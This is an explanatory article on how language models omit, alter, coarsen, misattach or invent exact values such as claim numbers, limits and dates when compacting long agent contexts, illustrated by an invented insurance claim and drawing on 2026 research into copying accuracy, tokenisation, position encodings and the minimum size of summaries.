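# How language models change or lose numbers, dates and identifiers when they summarise their own context

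## What happens to an exact value when a model rewrites its context

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting how a piece of text continues. On a long task, that text can exceed what the model can process at once. The usual remedy is to have the model summarise the text and continue from the summary alone. A summary can reword a document heavily and still keep its gist, but it has to copy exact values unchanged. An exact value is a string, such as an amount of money, a date, an account number, a file path or a policy limit, that becomes useless or misleading if one character changes.

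### Context and the context window

A model's context is the text it works from when it writes: its instructions, any documents, the earlier messages and the results of any tools it has used. Software measures this text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the most text a model can work with at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, describes the window as a "working memory", separate from the data that trained the model. A model may have learned in training what a deductible is, but its training data doesn't include the number of a claim filed last week. Once that number leaves the context, the model can only look it up again or make one up.

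Claude's context windows range from 200,000 to a million tokens. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* equates a million tokens to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Someone asking questions in a chat will rarely fill a window that size, but an agent can. An agent is a model running in a loop. It requests a tool (a search, a file, a database query), software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the longer context and makes its next request. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. Each developer request led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The context grew at more than 96% of steps, by roughly 1,800 tokens each time. At that pace a 200,000-token window fills after about 110 calls, and at least a tenth of the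 sessions ran longer than that.

Anthropic's interface rejects any request whose input exceeds the context window, so work stops when the window is full. Developers often have reason to shorten the context well before then. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count rises, and a longer context also costs more because each call re-reads all of it. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that this re-reading accounted for up to 73% of the cost of long sessions.

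### Compaction

Compaction replaces the older part of an agent's context with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. In a customer-service example from Anthropic, an agent classifies tickets, searches a knowledge base and drafts replies, and its history grows with every ticket. The software counts tokens each turn and, once the count passes a threshold, lets the current turn finish, requests a summary and replaces the history with it. The agent then takes the next ticket.

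The details vary by product. When a conversation approaches 272,000 tokens, Codex summarises only the earlier part, according to *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a paper on robot control. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the last few turns word for word, and it advises developers to write their own summarisation prompt if the default summary drops something a later turn needs. OpenAI offers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item, which developers cannot read to check whether a figure was kept.

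Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of their sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. Most compactions (86.5%) happened while the agent was partway through a request. When a session is compacted several times, a later summary may be based on an earlier one, with the original text no longer in the context.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, point out that such a summary is a prediction of what the rest of the session will need, and that it is a new text whose change of voice can alter which matters read as settled and which as open. Pi, an open-source coding agent, tells the agent at the start of the new context that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Claude Code also warns that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. An agent with the transcript can in principle recover a lost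 value, but it has to suspect a loss before it will look.

### An insurance claim, summarised badly

In an invented insurance file, claim CLM-2026-0048317 is for a burst pipe on 14 March 2026, and the repair bill is $58,350. The policy has a $2,500 deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears), a general limit of $500,000 and a separate limit of $50,000 for water damage. Under the policy, the deductible comes off the loss before the limit applies.

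That order is common in property insurance. Under the standard flood wording in PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Flood Program Loss Conditions and Definitions* (2018), the insurer subtracts the deductible from the loss and pays the result or the limit, whichever is less. *Property Deductibles*, from Big I, an association of American insurance agents, gives the example of a $220,000 fire loss with a $5,000 deductible and a $200,000 limit. The loss less the deductible is $215,000, so the owner receives the full $200,000. But the blog Property Insurance Coverage Law describes a standard homeowners form that applies the special limit first and the deductible second, which would give $47,500 for the burst pipe. A summary of the file therefore also has to state the order of the two steps.

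Suppose the agent handling the claim runs out of room, and a model writes this:

> Claim CLM-2026-0048371 concerns a burst pipe in March 2026. The repair bill was $58,350, and the policyholder's $2,500 deductible comes off the loss first. The policy covers water damage up to $500,000. The insurer must pay by 30 April 2026. The next step is to calculate and send the payment.

Nothing in the summary looks odd. The bill less the deductible is $55,850. With the whole file in its context, the agent compares that with the water-damage limit and pays the smaller amount, $50,000. With only the summary, it compares $55,850 with $500,000 and pays $55,850. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but the insurer has paid $5,850 too much.

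The summary contains one example of each of the five ways in which an exact value can go wrong.

| In the file | In the summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Water-damage limit of $50,000 | Nothing | Omission: the value is missing |
| CLM-2026-0048317 | CLM-2026-0048371 | Alteration: the value appears but has changed |
| 14 March 2026 | March 2026 | Coarsening: a vaguer value stands in for the exact one |
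| General limit of $500,000 | $500,000 as the limit for water damage | Misattachment: a correctly copied value belongs to something else |
| No payment deadline | 30 April 2026 | Invention: the value has no basis in the source |

The omission is enough to cause the overpayment, but giving the wrong limit for water damage makes the error much harder to catch. If the summary had given $500,000 as the general limit, an agent might have remembered that water damage often has its own limit and reopened the policy. When the summary gives $500,000 as the water-damage limit, the agent has no reason to check. The error is in a qualifier, meaning words that restrict how a value applies, such as "for water damage", "per claim" or "unaudited". Here the qualifier has moved from one amount to another. A program that searched the file for each figure in the summary would flag the claim number and the deadline,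 but not the $500,000, because that figure does appear in the file.

The other errors don't affect this calculation, but they could do a lot of harm in other tasks. The claim number has two digits swapped and still looks like a claim number, so a lookup will return nothing or, worse, another customer's file. "March 2026" is correct, but if the policy had renewed on 15 March with different limits, the month alone would not settle which terms apply. The invented deadline might lead the agent to pay before somebody has checked the invoice.

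### Two files with the same summary

*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a more capable agent could not work out the missing limit. Let C(H) be the compact version of a history H. Because compaction discards information, two different histories, H₁ and H₂, can have the same compact version, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂). If the answer to a question depends on the difference between them, the model cannot recover that difference, because it receives the same text in both cases.

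In the insurance example, H₁ is the file above. H₂ is identical except that the policy has no separate limit for water damage, so the general limit applies and the correct payment is $55,850. A model could write the same summary for both files. An agent working from that summary would arrive at the same payment for both, and the payment would be wrong for at least one of them. If the agent's answers vary randomly from run to run, each possible payment has the same probability for both files. Replacing the agent with a better model would not help, because the fact that distinguishes the files would still be missing from its input.

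Such pairs must exist whenever summaries have to be shorter than the histories they replace, since there are more long texts than short ones. This doesn't determine which details are lost. A summary of a few lines has room for every value in the burst-pipe claim, and only experiments can show how often models keep such values. The argument also applies only if the agent has nothing but the summary to go on. An agent that can reopen the policy can recover the limit, provided something prompts it to. A clause such as "a separate limit applies to water damage, see the policy" would distinguish H₁ from H₂ even without giving the number.

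### Rounding, and what later steps need

A workable test is to count a changed figure as an error only if a later action needs the exact value. For example, the agent does no harm by telling a manager that it is working on a water claim of about $58,000.

The effect of rounding depends as much on what the agent does with the number as on the number itself. If the agent puts the rounded bill of $58,000 through the correct calculation, the payment is still $50,000, because any bill of $52,500 or more reaches the water-damage limit. Under the calculation for H₂, where only the general limit applies, the payment comes to $55,500, which is $350 too low. If the agent has to match the contractor's invoice against a bank transfer, the rounded figure will not match. Programming can be stricter still. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (Zou, Wang and Hao, 2026) notes that a common editing tool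 replaces a passage only if the agent supplies the existing text exactly, so even an accurate paraphrase of the file will not work.

The test is hard to apply because a model writes the summary before the later actions happen, so it has to guess what they will need. Park and colleagues measured how much of their tool results agents later used in runs on coding, command-line and document-search benchmarks. They counted a line as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a path or a number. Agents used 27% of the tokens in these results, and 36% of the results went entirely unused. The agents could therefore have dropped most of this material without harm if they had known in advance which parts they would need. The 27% figure is probably a little low, since an agent can take account of a line without repeating anything from it.

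### How much of the context is tool results

Exact values tend to collect in tool results. In the burst-pipe claim, the agent would have received all of them this way, from a claims database, a policy document and an invoice. Tool results also make up most of what an agent reads. Zou and colleagues put their share at 69% of the tokens in CoderForge, a collection of coding-agent runs. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a dataset of agents developing research ideas, they account for 76.5% of the characters, and the model's own reasoning accounts for nearly all the rest. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026), source text from searches filled 85.0% of the final context for one search agent and 62.3% for another. Those two figures are somewhat high because they leave out the system instructions, the tool descriptions and the original question. The measures differ too much to average, but tool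 results make up well over half in each.

Tool results mix text that can be heavily compressed with strings that must stay exact. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested the effect of compressing both. Their method merges parts of a tool result into "soft tokens", internal vectors that the model reads in place of words, and normally leaves identifiers, numbers and similar strings as ordinary text. They ran it with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent completed 32.14% of the tasks without compression and 33.33% with compression that protected the exact strings. When compression did not protect them, the agent completed 20.83%, which is 21 fewer tasks than with protection, and generated about a third more text, which He and colleagues attributed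 to longer attempts at recovery.

The protection also covered the instructions for calling each app, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to lost numbers and identifiers. Soft tokens fail somewhat differently from written summaries, because they contain no sentences that a reader could check for errors.

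## Copying lists of numbers and identifiers

A model must be able to copy an account number to keep it in a summary. The simplest test of this ability gives the model a list in its context and asks it to write the list out unchanged, without having to decide what matters.

### Long decimals copied into code

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test of 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models were given lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimals, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, and had to write Python code containing every number. In one version of the task they only had to define a variable for each number, while in the other they had to write code that adds the numbers up, with a separate constant for each. Each model attempted both versions 100 times at each list length, for a total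 of 6,600 runs.

A program then searched each answer for every number as an exact string, so it counted a rounded decimal as missing. It did not check which variable held which number, so a number assigned to the wrong variable would have passed as correct.

| Numbers in the list | Average share copied | Average count copied | Most copied in any run | Perfect runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 63 | 100 | 909 of 2,200 |
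| 300 | 15.7% | 47 | 269 | 0 of 2,200 |
| 500 | 7.1% | 36 | 271 | 0 of 2,200 |

The average run reproduced fewer numbers in total when given 500 to copy than when given 100. Model size explains little of the difference between models. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), copied 99.7% of the 100-number lists, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 236 billion, copied 44.8%. The best performer, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:120b, was perfect in every run at 100 numbers but averaged 74% at 300 and 36% at 500.

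### What a constant error rate would predict

Even a very reliable model should produce fewer perfect copies as lists get longer. If a model copies each number correctly with probability q, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect list of N numbers is q^N. With q = 0.999, or one mistake per thousand numbers on average, that chance is 90% for 100 numbers, 74% for 300 and 61% for 500.

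The measured fall is much steeper than this model predicts. Under the model, longer lists produce fewer perfect runs, but the average share of numbers copied stays at q. In the experiment, that share fell from 63% to 7%. gpt-oss:120b copied about 20,000 numbers without an error in the 100-number runs, so its error rate there was below roughly 0.00015 per number (with 95% confidence). At that rate, more than 92% of its 500-number runs should have been perfect, but none was.

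So q must fall as the list grows, or the mistakes must come in clusters, or both. Haque and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of their position in the list. A computer program copying a list keeps a counter, but a language model has to work out which number comes next from the text so far, including any mistakes it has already written. The mistakes do look clustered. If they were independent, a run would almost never contain no correct numbers, but across all the models this happened in 45% of the 300-number runs and 57% of the 500-number runs. At 300 numbers, the smaller gpt-oss:20b copied 214 or more in half of its runs and none in a quarter of them.

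### Truncation, and how numbers split into tokens

Answers being cut short may explain part of this. The highest count was 269 with 300 numbers to copy and 271 with 500, roughly as expected if answers hit a fixed length limit. Haque and colleagues did not analyse the raw outputs and acknowledge that they cannot rule out truncation.

A small context window might account for the blanks, if the software dropped part of the prompt to make it fit. A limit on answer length would not, because a truncated answer still contains the first numbers on the list. The paper doesn't name the software or the window size, but labels such as "gpt-oss:120b" follow the naming style of Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own hardware. Ollama's documentation gives a default window of 4,096 tokens. However, its *Context length* gives larger defaults, up to 256,000 tokens, for machines with more graphics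 memory, so a small window is only a possible explanation.

Whether a list and its copy fit in the context window depends on how the model's tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, splits digits. Some tokenisers put up to three digits in a token, while others give each digit its own. The decimal quoted above takes 11 tokens, counting the point, if its digits are grouped in threes from the left, and 29 if each digit is separate. A list of 100 such numbers therefore takes about 1,100 or 2,900 tokens, and the copy takes at least as many again. A 4,096-token window would hold both the list and the copy if the digits are grouped, but not if they are separate.

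At 100 numbers, the five models that group digits in threes (the two gpt-oss models and three built on Llama 3) averaged 97% or more. The other six, which split numbers into single digits, averaged between 9% and 45% and had no perfect runs. Their lower scores may be due to a small context window or to having nearly three times as many tokens to get right. A 4,096-token window cannot fully explain the gap, because gpt-oss:120b and Code Llama each had a run with more numbers than such a window could hold alongside the list.

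Tokenisation matters for short values too, because a change of format can change the tokens. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits 58350 into 583 and 50, but splits 58,350 into 58, a comma and 350. The two versions share no tokens, so a model that moves the amount from an invoice into code, where the comma must be removed, has to write the number with different tokens.

The January test is good evidence that these 11 models, as Haque and colleagues ran them, could not reliably copy 300 long decimals. It provides little evidence about why they failed, and it included none of the leading commercial models.

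### Leading models and repetitive strings

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested five models in June: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. In one task the model had to repeat a string made of two symbols, between 128 and 4,095 symbols long. Some strings were 95% one symbol. The team built others by starting with one symbol and repeatedly writing the string out twice with a random symbol in between, so that long stretches recur with small differences.

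In a second task, closer to office work, the prompt contained 200 to 500 simulated sensor readings, separated by commas, and the model had to return them as a Python list. The readings had two decimal places and repeated in a cycle of 2 to 10 values.

Every model failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs. Accuracy, here the share of answers with no errors, fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. Truncation is an unlikely cause this time, because the answer limit for the doubled strings and the sensor lists was at least 8,192 tokens, about twice what the longest answer needed. Wen and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning mode in DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low in Gemini, so these models could have scored higher.

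To isolate repetition, the researchers took a random block of 4 to 10 letters, repeated it until the string had 1,000 letters, and then flipped each letter with a fixed probability. With a four-letter block, about 92% of the blocks stay intact at a 2% chance of flipping (0.98⁴), and about 32% at a 25% chance. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen all copied the string less accurately as the share of intact blocks rose. A person would instead struggle more with the damaged string, because "the same four letters 250 times" is easy to remember.

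Guo, Yang and colleagues found a starker version of the same contrast in *Copying Under Repetition* (October 2026). Leading models copied random lowercase strings of up to 3,000 characters almost perfectly, but often continued too long or stopped early when the string contained long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters.

### Copying by position and copying by matching

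All these models are transformers. Before writing each token, a transformer assigns a weight to every earlier token and draws most heavily on those with the highest weights, a process called attention. The weights depend on what the tokens are and how far apart they are. The model gets the distances from its position encoding, which in most current models is RoPE. Wen and colleagues describe two ways attention could copy a string.

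To copy by position, a model finds the k-th token of the original and writes it as the k-th token of the copy. If the original has n tokens and b tokens of instructions separate it from the copy, each copied token is n + b places after its source. With five tokens of instructions, the distance is 305 for a 300-token list and 505 for a 500-token list. RoPE makes it easy for a model to learn to look back a fixed distance, but this distance changes from list to list, so the model has to compute it each time.

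A model that copies by matching doesn't need to count its position in the list. It looks in the original for the last few tokens it has written, then writes whatever follows them there. Suppose the original is 4 7 2 9 4 7 5 1, and the copy has reached 4 7 2 9 4 7. The pair "4 7" occurs twice in the original, followed once by 2 and once by 5, so matching on two tokens doesn't determine which to write. Matching on three gives the correct 5, because "9 4 7" occurs only once. If the model writes 2 instead, it returns to near the start of the list and may repeat the same tokens.

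When a model copies a random string, a short stretch is usually enough to identify its place. In a repeating cycle of sensor readings, a stretch of any length recurs a few values later. The model may still write the right next value, because every repetition continues in the same way, but the match doesn't show which repetition it has reached or when to stop. A string of three hundred b's is the extreme case, because every b except the last is followed by another b.

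The evidence that models use a mixture of the two methods comes partly from small transformers. Wen and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer with an encoding like RoPE cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols, whereas two layers are enough. Larger models can therefore copy by position, but whether they do depends on training. When Wen and colleagues trained a two-layer model on strings of up to 100 symbols, some of its attention was fixed on the markers around the string, as counting would require, and some followed local matches. In a string that the model miscopied, its last layer also gave heavy weight to wrong tokens near the right one. *Born a Transformer (2025)* cautioned that findings on small transformers trained from scratch may not carry over to large commercial ones. Large models do fail when the text is long and when it repeats, as the mixture predicts,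 but nobody has traced the cause inside GPT-5.5.

### Giving text rows and columns

If the problem is that the distance between a copied token and its source changes with the length of the list, one remedy is a position encoding that keeps this distance constant. Wen and colleagues propose 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at each line break. When the original is on one line and the copy is on another, each copied token's source is always the same number of rows up, and either in the same column or a fixed number of columns to the side, regardless of the string's length.

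Researchers trained two language models of 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in their position encoding, with one using RoPE and the other 2D-RoPE. They then gave both extra training on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. Both models copied strings of that length nearly perfectly. At 2,000 tokens, the RoPE model copied 26.8% of strings correctly and the 2D-RoPE model copied 100%. The scores were 0% and 92% at 4,000 tokens, and 0% and 61.8% at 8,000. The two models did about equally well on general reasoning questions.

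Guo and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, and theirs is the clearest demonstration of copying by position. Their encoding records each token's distance from a start marker as the remainders after dividing that distance by 5, 7, 11 and 13. No two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 leave the same four remainders. Small models trained on strings of up to 2,000 characters copied almost perfectly up to 5,000. Just past 5,005, where the remainders start to repeat, accuracy on random strings collapsed. Copying by matching would not explain a failure at that length.

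Neither encoding can help an existing model, because a model has to be trained with the encoding from the start. It is also unclear how much 2D-RoPE would help with a summary. The deductible might be at the end of a long line in the policy but near the beginning of a line in the summary, while the claim number moves in the opposite direction, so no single column offset would fit both.

### Keys and legal citations

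In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had three small open models copy random strings that look more like identifiers, in the style of the OpenSSH keys computers use to log in to one another. The models copied between 43% and 67% of the strings exactly. In one failure, the model wrote a lowercase p instead of a capital P but copied the characters around it correctly.

A language model scores every possible next token, and Zhang and colleagues found that the correct token usually scores highest by a wide margin. When the model makes a copying error, the correct token tends to score a close second. A small add-on that adjusts the scores at such points raised the average for keys from 55% to 88% without changing the models themselves.

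Zhang and colleagues also asked models to extract clauses from contracts, and even DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 56%. Much of the shortfall probably came from having to find the right clause, stop at the right place and put the text into a set format, rather than from copying. Extra training on such tasks raised the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, from 6% to 90% on contracts but only from 54% to 56% on keys. It apparently learned what a contract answer should look like much more easily than it learned to copy random characters correctly.

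The largest test on real identifiers shows the same difficulty. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the full details of a legal source and asked for a citation in *Bluebook* format. The *Bluebook* is the standard American manual for legal citation and is more than 500 pages long. On average, the models produced a fully correct citation 42.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 51.3%.

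That figure alone is a poor measure of copying, because the scoring also counted italics and small capitals. On law-review citations, GPT-5.6 Sol in reasoning mode scored 25.3%, or 64.5% with typeface ignored. Dahl and Martínez then had models only sort the details into fields, such as party names and page numbers, and used an ordinary program for the formatting. The best accuracy rose to 85.5%. A miscopied field would have made the citation wrong, so copying errors affected at most about one citation in seven with this method, and probably fewer, because sorting and formatting can also go wrong.

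The individual errors are more worrying than the average. In a citation to an unpublished Mississippi case, a model replaced the docket number 2017-CA-00822-SCT with "283 So. 3d 1199", a reference to a printed volume that does not contain the case. Another answer dropped the author of an article. Both prompts contained the correct details. Dahl and Martínez describe errors this serious as rare. A possible cause, which tests with random strings cannot reveal, is that most published cases have a volume and page number, so the model may have learned to expect these and write them in place of a docket number.

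### How far account numbers resemble these strings

An account number is much more like a random string than like 300 b's, and it is short. The claim number in the burst-pipe file has 16 characters, and Guo and colleagues found that leading models copied random strings of 3,000 characters almost without error. Copying a handful of distinct values from a file, or a dozen facts in one of the agent relays, also involves far shorter lengths than those at which copying failed in these experiments.

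A loan statement may show the same instalment of $1,250.00 on 36 lines. If a model copies that column alone, each line is easy, but it has to stop after 36. Dates beside the payments would help because they make each line different. Identifiers issued in batches can also be hard to copy. Claims filed on the same morning might run from CLM-2026-0048317 to CLM-2026-0048342, and after writing "CLM-2026-00483" a model that copies by matching has 26 possible continuations. To choose correctly, it has to match further back, into the previous entry, or keep count. Haque and colleagues propose testing numbers that share a long opening and differ only in their last digits, which would be a much better guide to how models copy account numbers than testing a repeating wave.

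Summarising also prevents a model from copying by counting tokens. A summary selects values from a file and reorders them, so its k-th token doesn't correspond to the k-th token of the original. The model can then only find a value by matching the words around it. In the burst-pipe policy, the general limit and the water-damage limit both follow the words "limit of". If copying by matching works in summaries as it does in these tests, a model is most likely to copy a figure perfectly but attach it to the wrong thing when two values have the same label.

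## Compressing thousands of facts into a short summary

Current models easily copy a handful of distinct account numbers, but a summary often has room for only a small share of the values in its source, so the model has to leave out the rest. In 2026 two teams tested extreme cases, one with 2,000 drug measurements and the other with 15,000 web addresses.

### Two thousand measurements in 3,000 characters

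For *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) invented facts about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, such as a binding affinity of 47.3 nM between compound DRG-0042 and target TGT-017. In March they put lists of these facts in Claude Sonnet 4.5's context and asked it for individual values.

With the whole list in its context, the model scored 100% at nearly every length from 10 to 7,000 facts, and 99% at 3,000 and 5,000. Seven thousand facts filled 97.5% of its 200,000-token window, and 8,000 did not fit. The model also correctly answered every question about 1,000 facts chosen to be easy to confuse, many of which differed only in a gene mutation. Finding one value in a long list is evidently much easier than writing out the whole list.

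Zahn and Chana then had the model summarise 2,000 facts (111,000 characters) in about 3,000 characters, a compression ratio (source length divided by summary length) of 36.7. They picked 20 of the facts at random and asked for the values again. Working from the summary, the model gave the correct value for 8 (40%). For the other 12 (60%), it replied that it did not have the information rather than inventing a value.

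Twenty questions from a single run give only a rough estimate of the share of facts that survive, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 64%. The model invented no values for the 12 lost facts, but this does not rule out that it invents a value for one lost fact in five.

### Room for 55 facts

The 40% is hard to reconcile with the length of the summary. The 2,000 facts take up 111,000 characters, or about 55 each, so 3,000 characters have room for about 55 facts, or 2.7% of the list. If the summary held 55 facts, the chance that 8 or more of 20 random questions would be about them is roughly one in 30 million.

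Abbreviation doesn't make the 40% figure plausible. Forty per cent of 2,000 facts is 800, which leaves less than four characters for each. The value "47.3" alone takes four, without naming the compound or the target. Even at 19%, the bottom of the confidence range, each fact would get only eight characters.

Zahn and Chana do not reproduce the summary, so it is impossible to tell what went wrong. The summary may have been longer than they report, or the model may still have had access to the original facts. Compaction's score looks too high, and bias would have lowered it, because they were promoting a rival method, an external store of facts that scored 100% on the same questions. The safest reading is that most of the facts were lost, probably many more than 60%.

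### Other models and milder compression

Zahn and Chana repeated the test on four models at lower compression ratios. The table's second column gives the share of facts that would fit in the summary if copied in full.

| Compression ratio | Room for full copies | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no compaction) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
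| 5 | 20% | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 20 | 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

These results make Sonnet 4.5's 40% at a ratio of 36.7 look even odder, because the model recovered nothing at the lower ratios of 5, 10 and 20. Every score is a multiple of five, which is consistent with 20 questions per cell, so small differences mean little.

At a compression ratio of 20, all four models scored 5% or less, about what the available space would allow. Zahn and Chana conclude that the loss comes from storing facts in prose and does not depend on the model. That is convincing at high ratios but not at a ratio of 2. A fact written as "DRG-0042 TGT-017 BA 47.3" takes 24 characters, less than half the average in the original list, so a summary half as long as the source could have kept every fact. Lack of space therefore cannot explain why Opus kept most of them and GPT-5.4 apparently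 kept none. The models must have differed in what they wrote or in how much of the permitted length they used.

### The least space a summary needs

A character count is only a rough measure of how much a summary can hold. A value between 0.1 and 100.0 with one decimal place takes about 10 bits, and a printable character can carry about 6.5. A computer program could therefore pack all 2,000 measurements into roughly 3,000 characters of unreadable text, if it could work out each value's position from the compound and target. Readable text needs more characters than this, but a language model is unlikely to write or read such a code unaided.

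*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, August 2026) works out that limit by treating compaction as a game. One player sees the whole context and writes a summary of at most B bits. A question then arrives, and the other player has to answer it from the summary alone. Computer scientists already study the same problem as one-way communication, in which Alice holds some data and sends Bob a single message, and Bob uses it to answer a question Alice has not seen.

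Their main theorem states that the smallest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Alice and Bob do the same. The proof is brief because both problems require the same two functions. One turns the data into a message, and the other turns the message and the question into an answer. Chai and colleagues had argued that an agent cannot tell apart two files with the same summary. The theorem adds a way to calculate how many bits a summary needs to keep apart all the files that a later question might distinguish.

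It also lets known results about messages carry over to summaries. For the question of whether an item was on a list, the relevant result dates from 1978. Suppose a summary must recognise every one of N recorded items, and may wrongly accept a fraction ε of other items. It then needs at least

N × log₂(1/ε) bits.

Each additional bit per item halves the rate of false alarms. For 15,000 items and a 1% false-alarm rate, the minimum storage is about 100,000 bits. A data structure called a Bloom filter needs at most 44% more. It starts as a row of zeros. To record an item, a program computes a few positions from the item's characters and sets them to one. To check an item, the program computes its positions in the same way and accepts the item if they all hold ones.

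An agent that stores the full history could avoid these limits by writing a new summary for each question, but that is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarising an 800,000-token history in 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes per question.

### Fifteen thousand web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues used the limit to test Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context, about 500,000 tokens, and triggered a compaction. In the prompt, they told the model that the summary would be used only to decide whether a given address had been on the list, and that it could use whatever representation worked best. They then asked 200 yes-or-no questions, half about addresses on the list and half about others from the same public dataset. They ran the test three times with different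 samples.

| Run | Recorded addresses missed | Other addresses accepted | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97% | 4% | 50.5% |
| Second | 79% | 28% | 53.5% |
| Third | 63% | 48% | 55.5% |
| No compaction | 4% | 0% | 2% |

Always answering "no" would be wrong half the time, so the summaries were useless for this purpose. With the full list in the context, the model was wrong only 2% of the time, so it could read the list and understand the question.

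The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, counting eight bits per character, or less than one bit per address. For the first run, B/N is 14,300/15,000, or 0.95. An ideal summary that never missed a recorded address would wrongly accept 2^(−0.95), or 52%, of the unrecorded ones. Those make up half the questions, so its overall error would be 26%. A Bloom filter of the same size would have an error of about 32%. The formula assumes that no recorded address is missed. A summary that missed some could wrongly accept fewer unrecorded ones and lower its overall error to about 22%. An ideal summary would therefore get about 45 to 50 of 200 questions wrong, while the model got between 101 and 111 wrong.

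No summary in ordinary prose could come close to that ideal. The addresses average about 60 characters, so a summary of 1,800 characters has room for about 30 of them. Knowing those 30 for certain would lower the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

The model instead described what the list was like. All three summaries, which Tirmazi and colleagues print in full, mention fake PayPal pages, genealogy sites and addresses to do with Montreal and hockey, and warn that answers about whether an address is on the list will often be wrong. Each also gives a strategy for guessing from an address's general appearance. The strategies differ, which probably explains why the model rejected nearly everything in the first run and accepted about four in ten addresses in the third. Neither strategy could work, because the addresses on the list came from the same dataset as the others and looked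 like them. The same summaries would have been quite useful for answering a question such as whether the list contained any fake bank pages.

The description at least includes a warning, as did Sonnet 4.5's replies about missing drug measurements. But the URL questions accepted only "yes" or "no", so the model couldn't reply that it didn't know. An agent filling in a required form field is in a similar position.

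Much of the loss occurred because the summaries were short, and the compaction prompt set no length. A Bloom filter with a 1% false-alarm rate, written out in letters and digits, would take about 24,000 characters, one thirty-eighth the length of the list. Its overall error on these questions would be 0.5%. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a language model could reliably decode such a filter from its context, and suggest that a separate tool might hold it instead. They caution that they tested only one service, one model and one kind of question.

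### Compression ratio and omission

Both experiments used lists in which nearly every character mattered. Most files are not like that, so the compression ratio alone does not determine how many values a summary must omit. Suppose a source of L characters contains K exact values, and each needs c characters in the summary, including enough words to identify it. At a compression ratio of r, the summary has L/r characters, so the share of values it can hold is at most

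L / (r × K × c).

For the drug measurements, with c at 24 characters, L/(K × c) is about 2.3. A summary with a compression ratio above that must omit some facts, and at a ratio of 36.7 it must omit at least 94% of them. An insurance file of 100,000 characters might contain only 20 important values of 50 characters each. L/(K × c) is then 100, so a summary at a ratio of 36.7 could keep every value and have more than half its length left for other content.

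Models omit values even when a summary has room for them. In *LANTERN* (2026), a test of conversation memory, summaries could use up to 6,000 characters for conversations that contained about 20 test facts each, or about 300 characters per fact. Only 63% of the 1,894 facts were recoverable. A language model judged whether each answer was present in meaning, so a rounded number could have passed, and the share of exact values kept may have been lower. In Zahn and Chana's test of project constraints, most constraints survived the first summary, which had about 130 characters for each.

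When there is room to spare, the main difficulty is predicting which facts a later step will need. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a survey of compression methods, reports that methods given the question in advance stay accurate at higher compression ratios than methods that aren't. It also points out that a rewritten summary doesn't guarantee that the dropped facts were irrelevant. In the URL test, the model could predict the type of question but not which addresses would come up, so it had no basis for choosing which addresses to keep.

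Newer models still lose a lot of information at moderate compression ratios. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had twelve models compress the histories of partly finished agent tasks to about a tenth of their length. They used only tasks the agent had completed in all three trial runs. After compaction, the agent completed 56.7% of them on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. The benchmark counts finished tasks, so it does not directly measure how many values survive. The agent also got only as many further actions as the original successful run had needed, so having to look something up again could make it fail.

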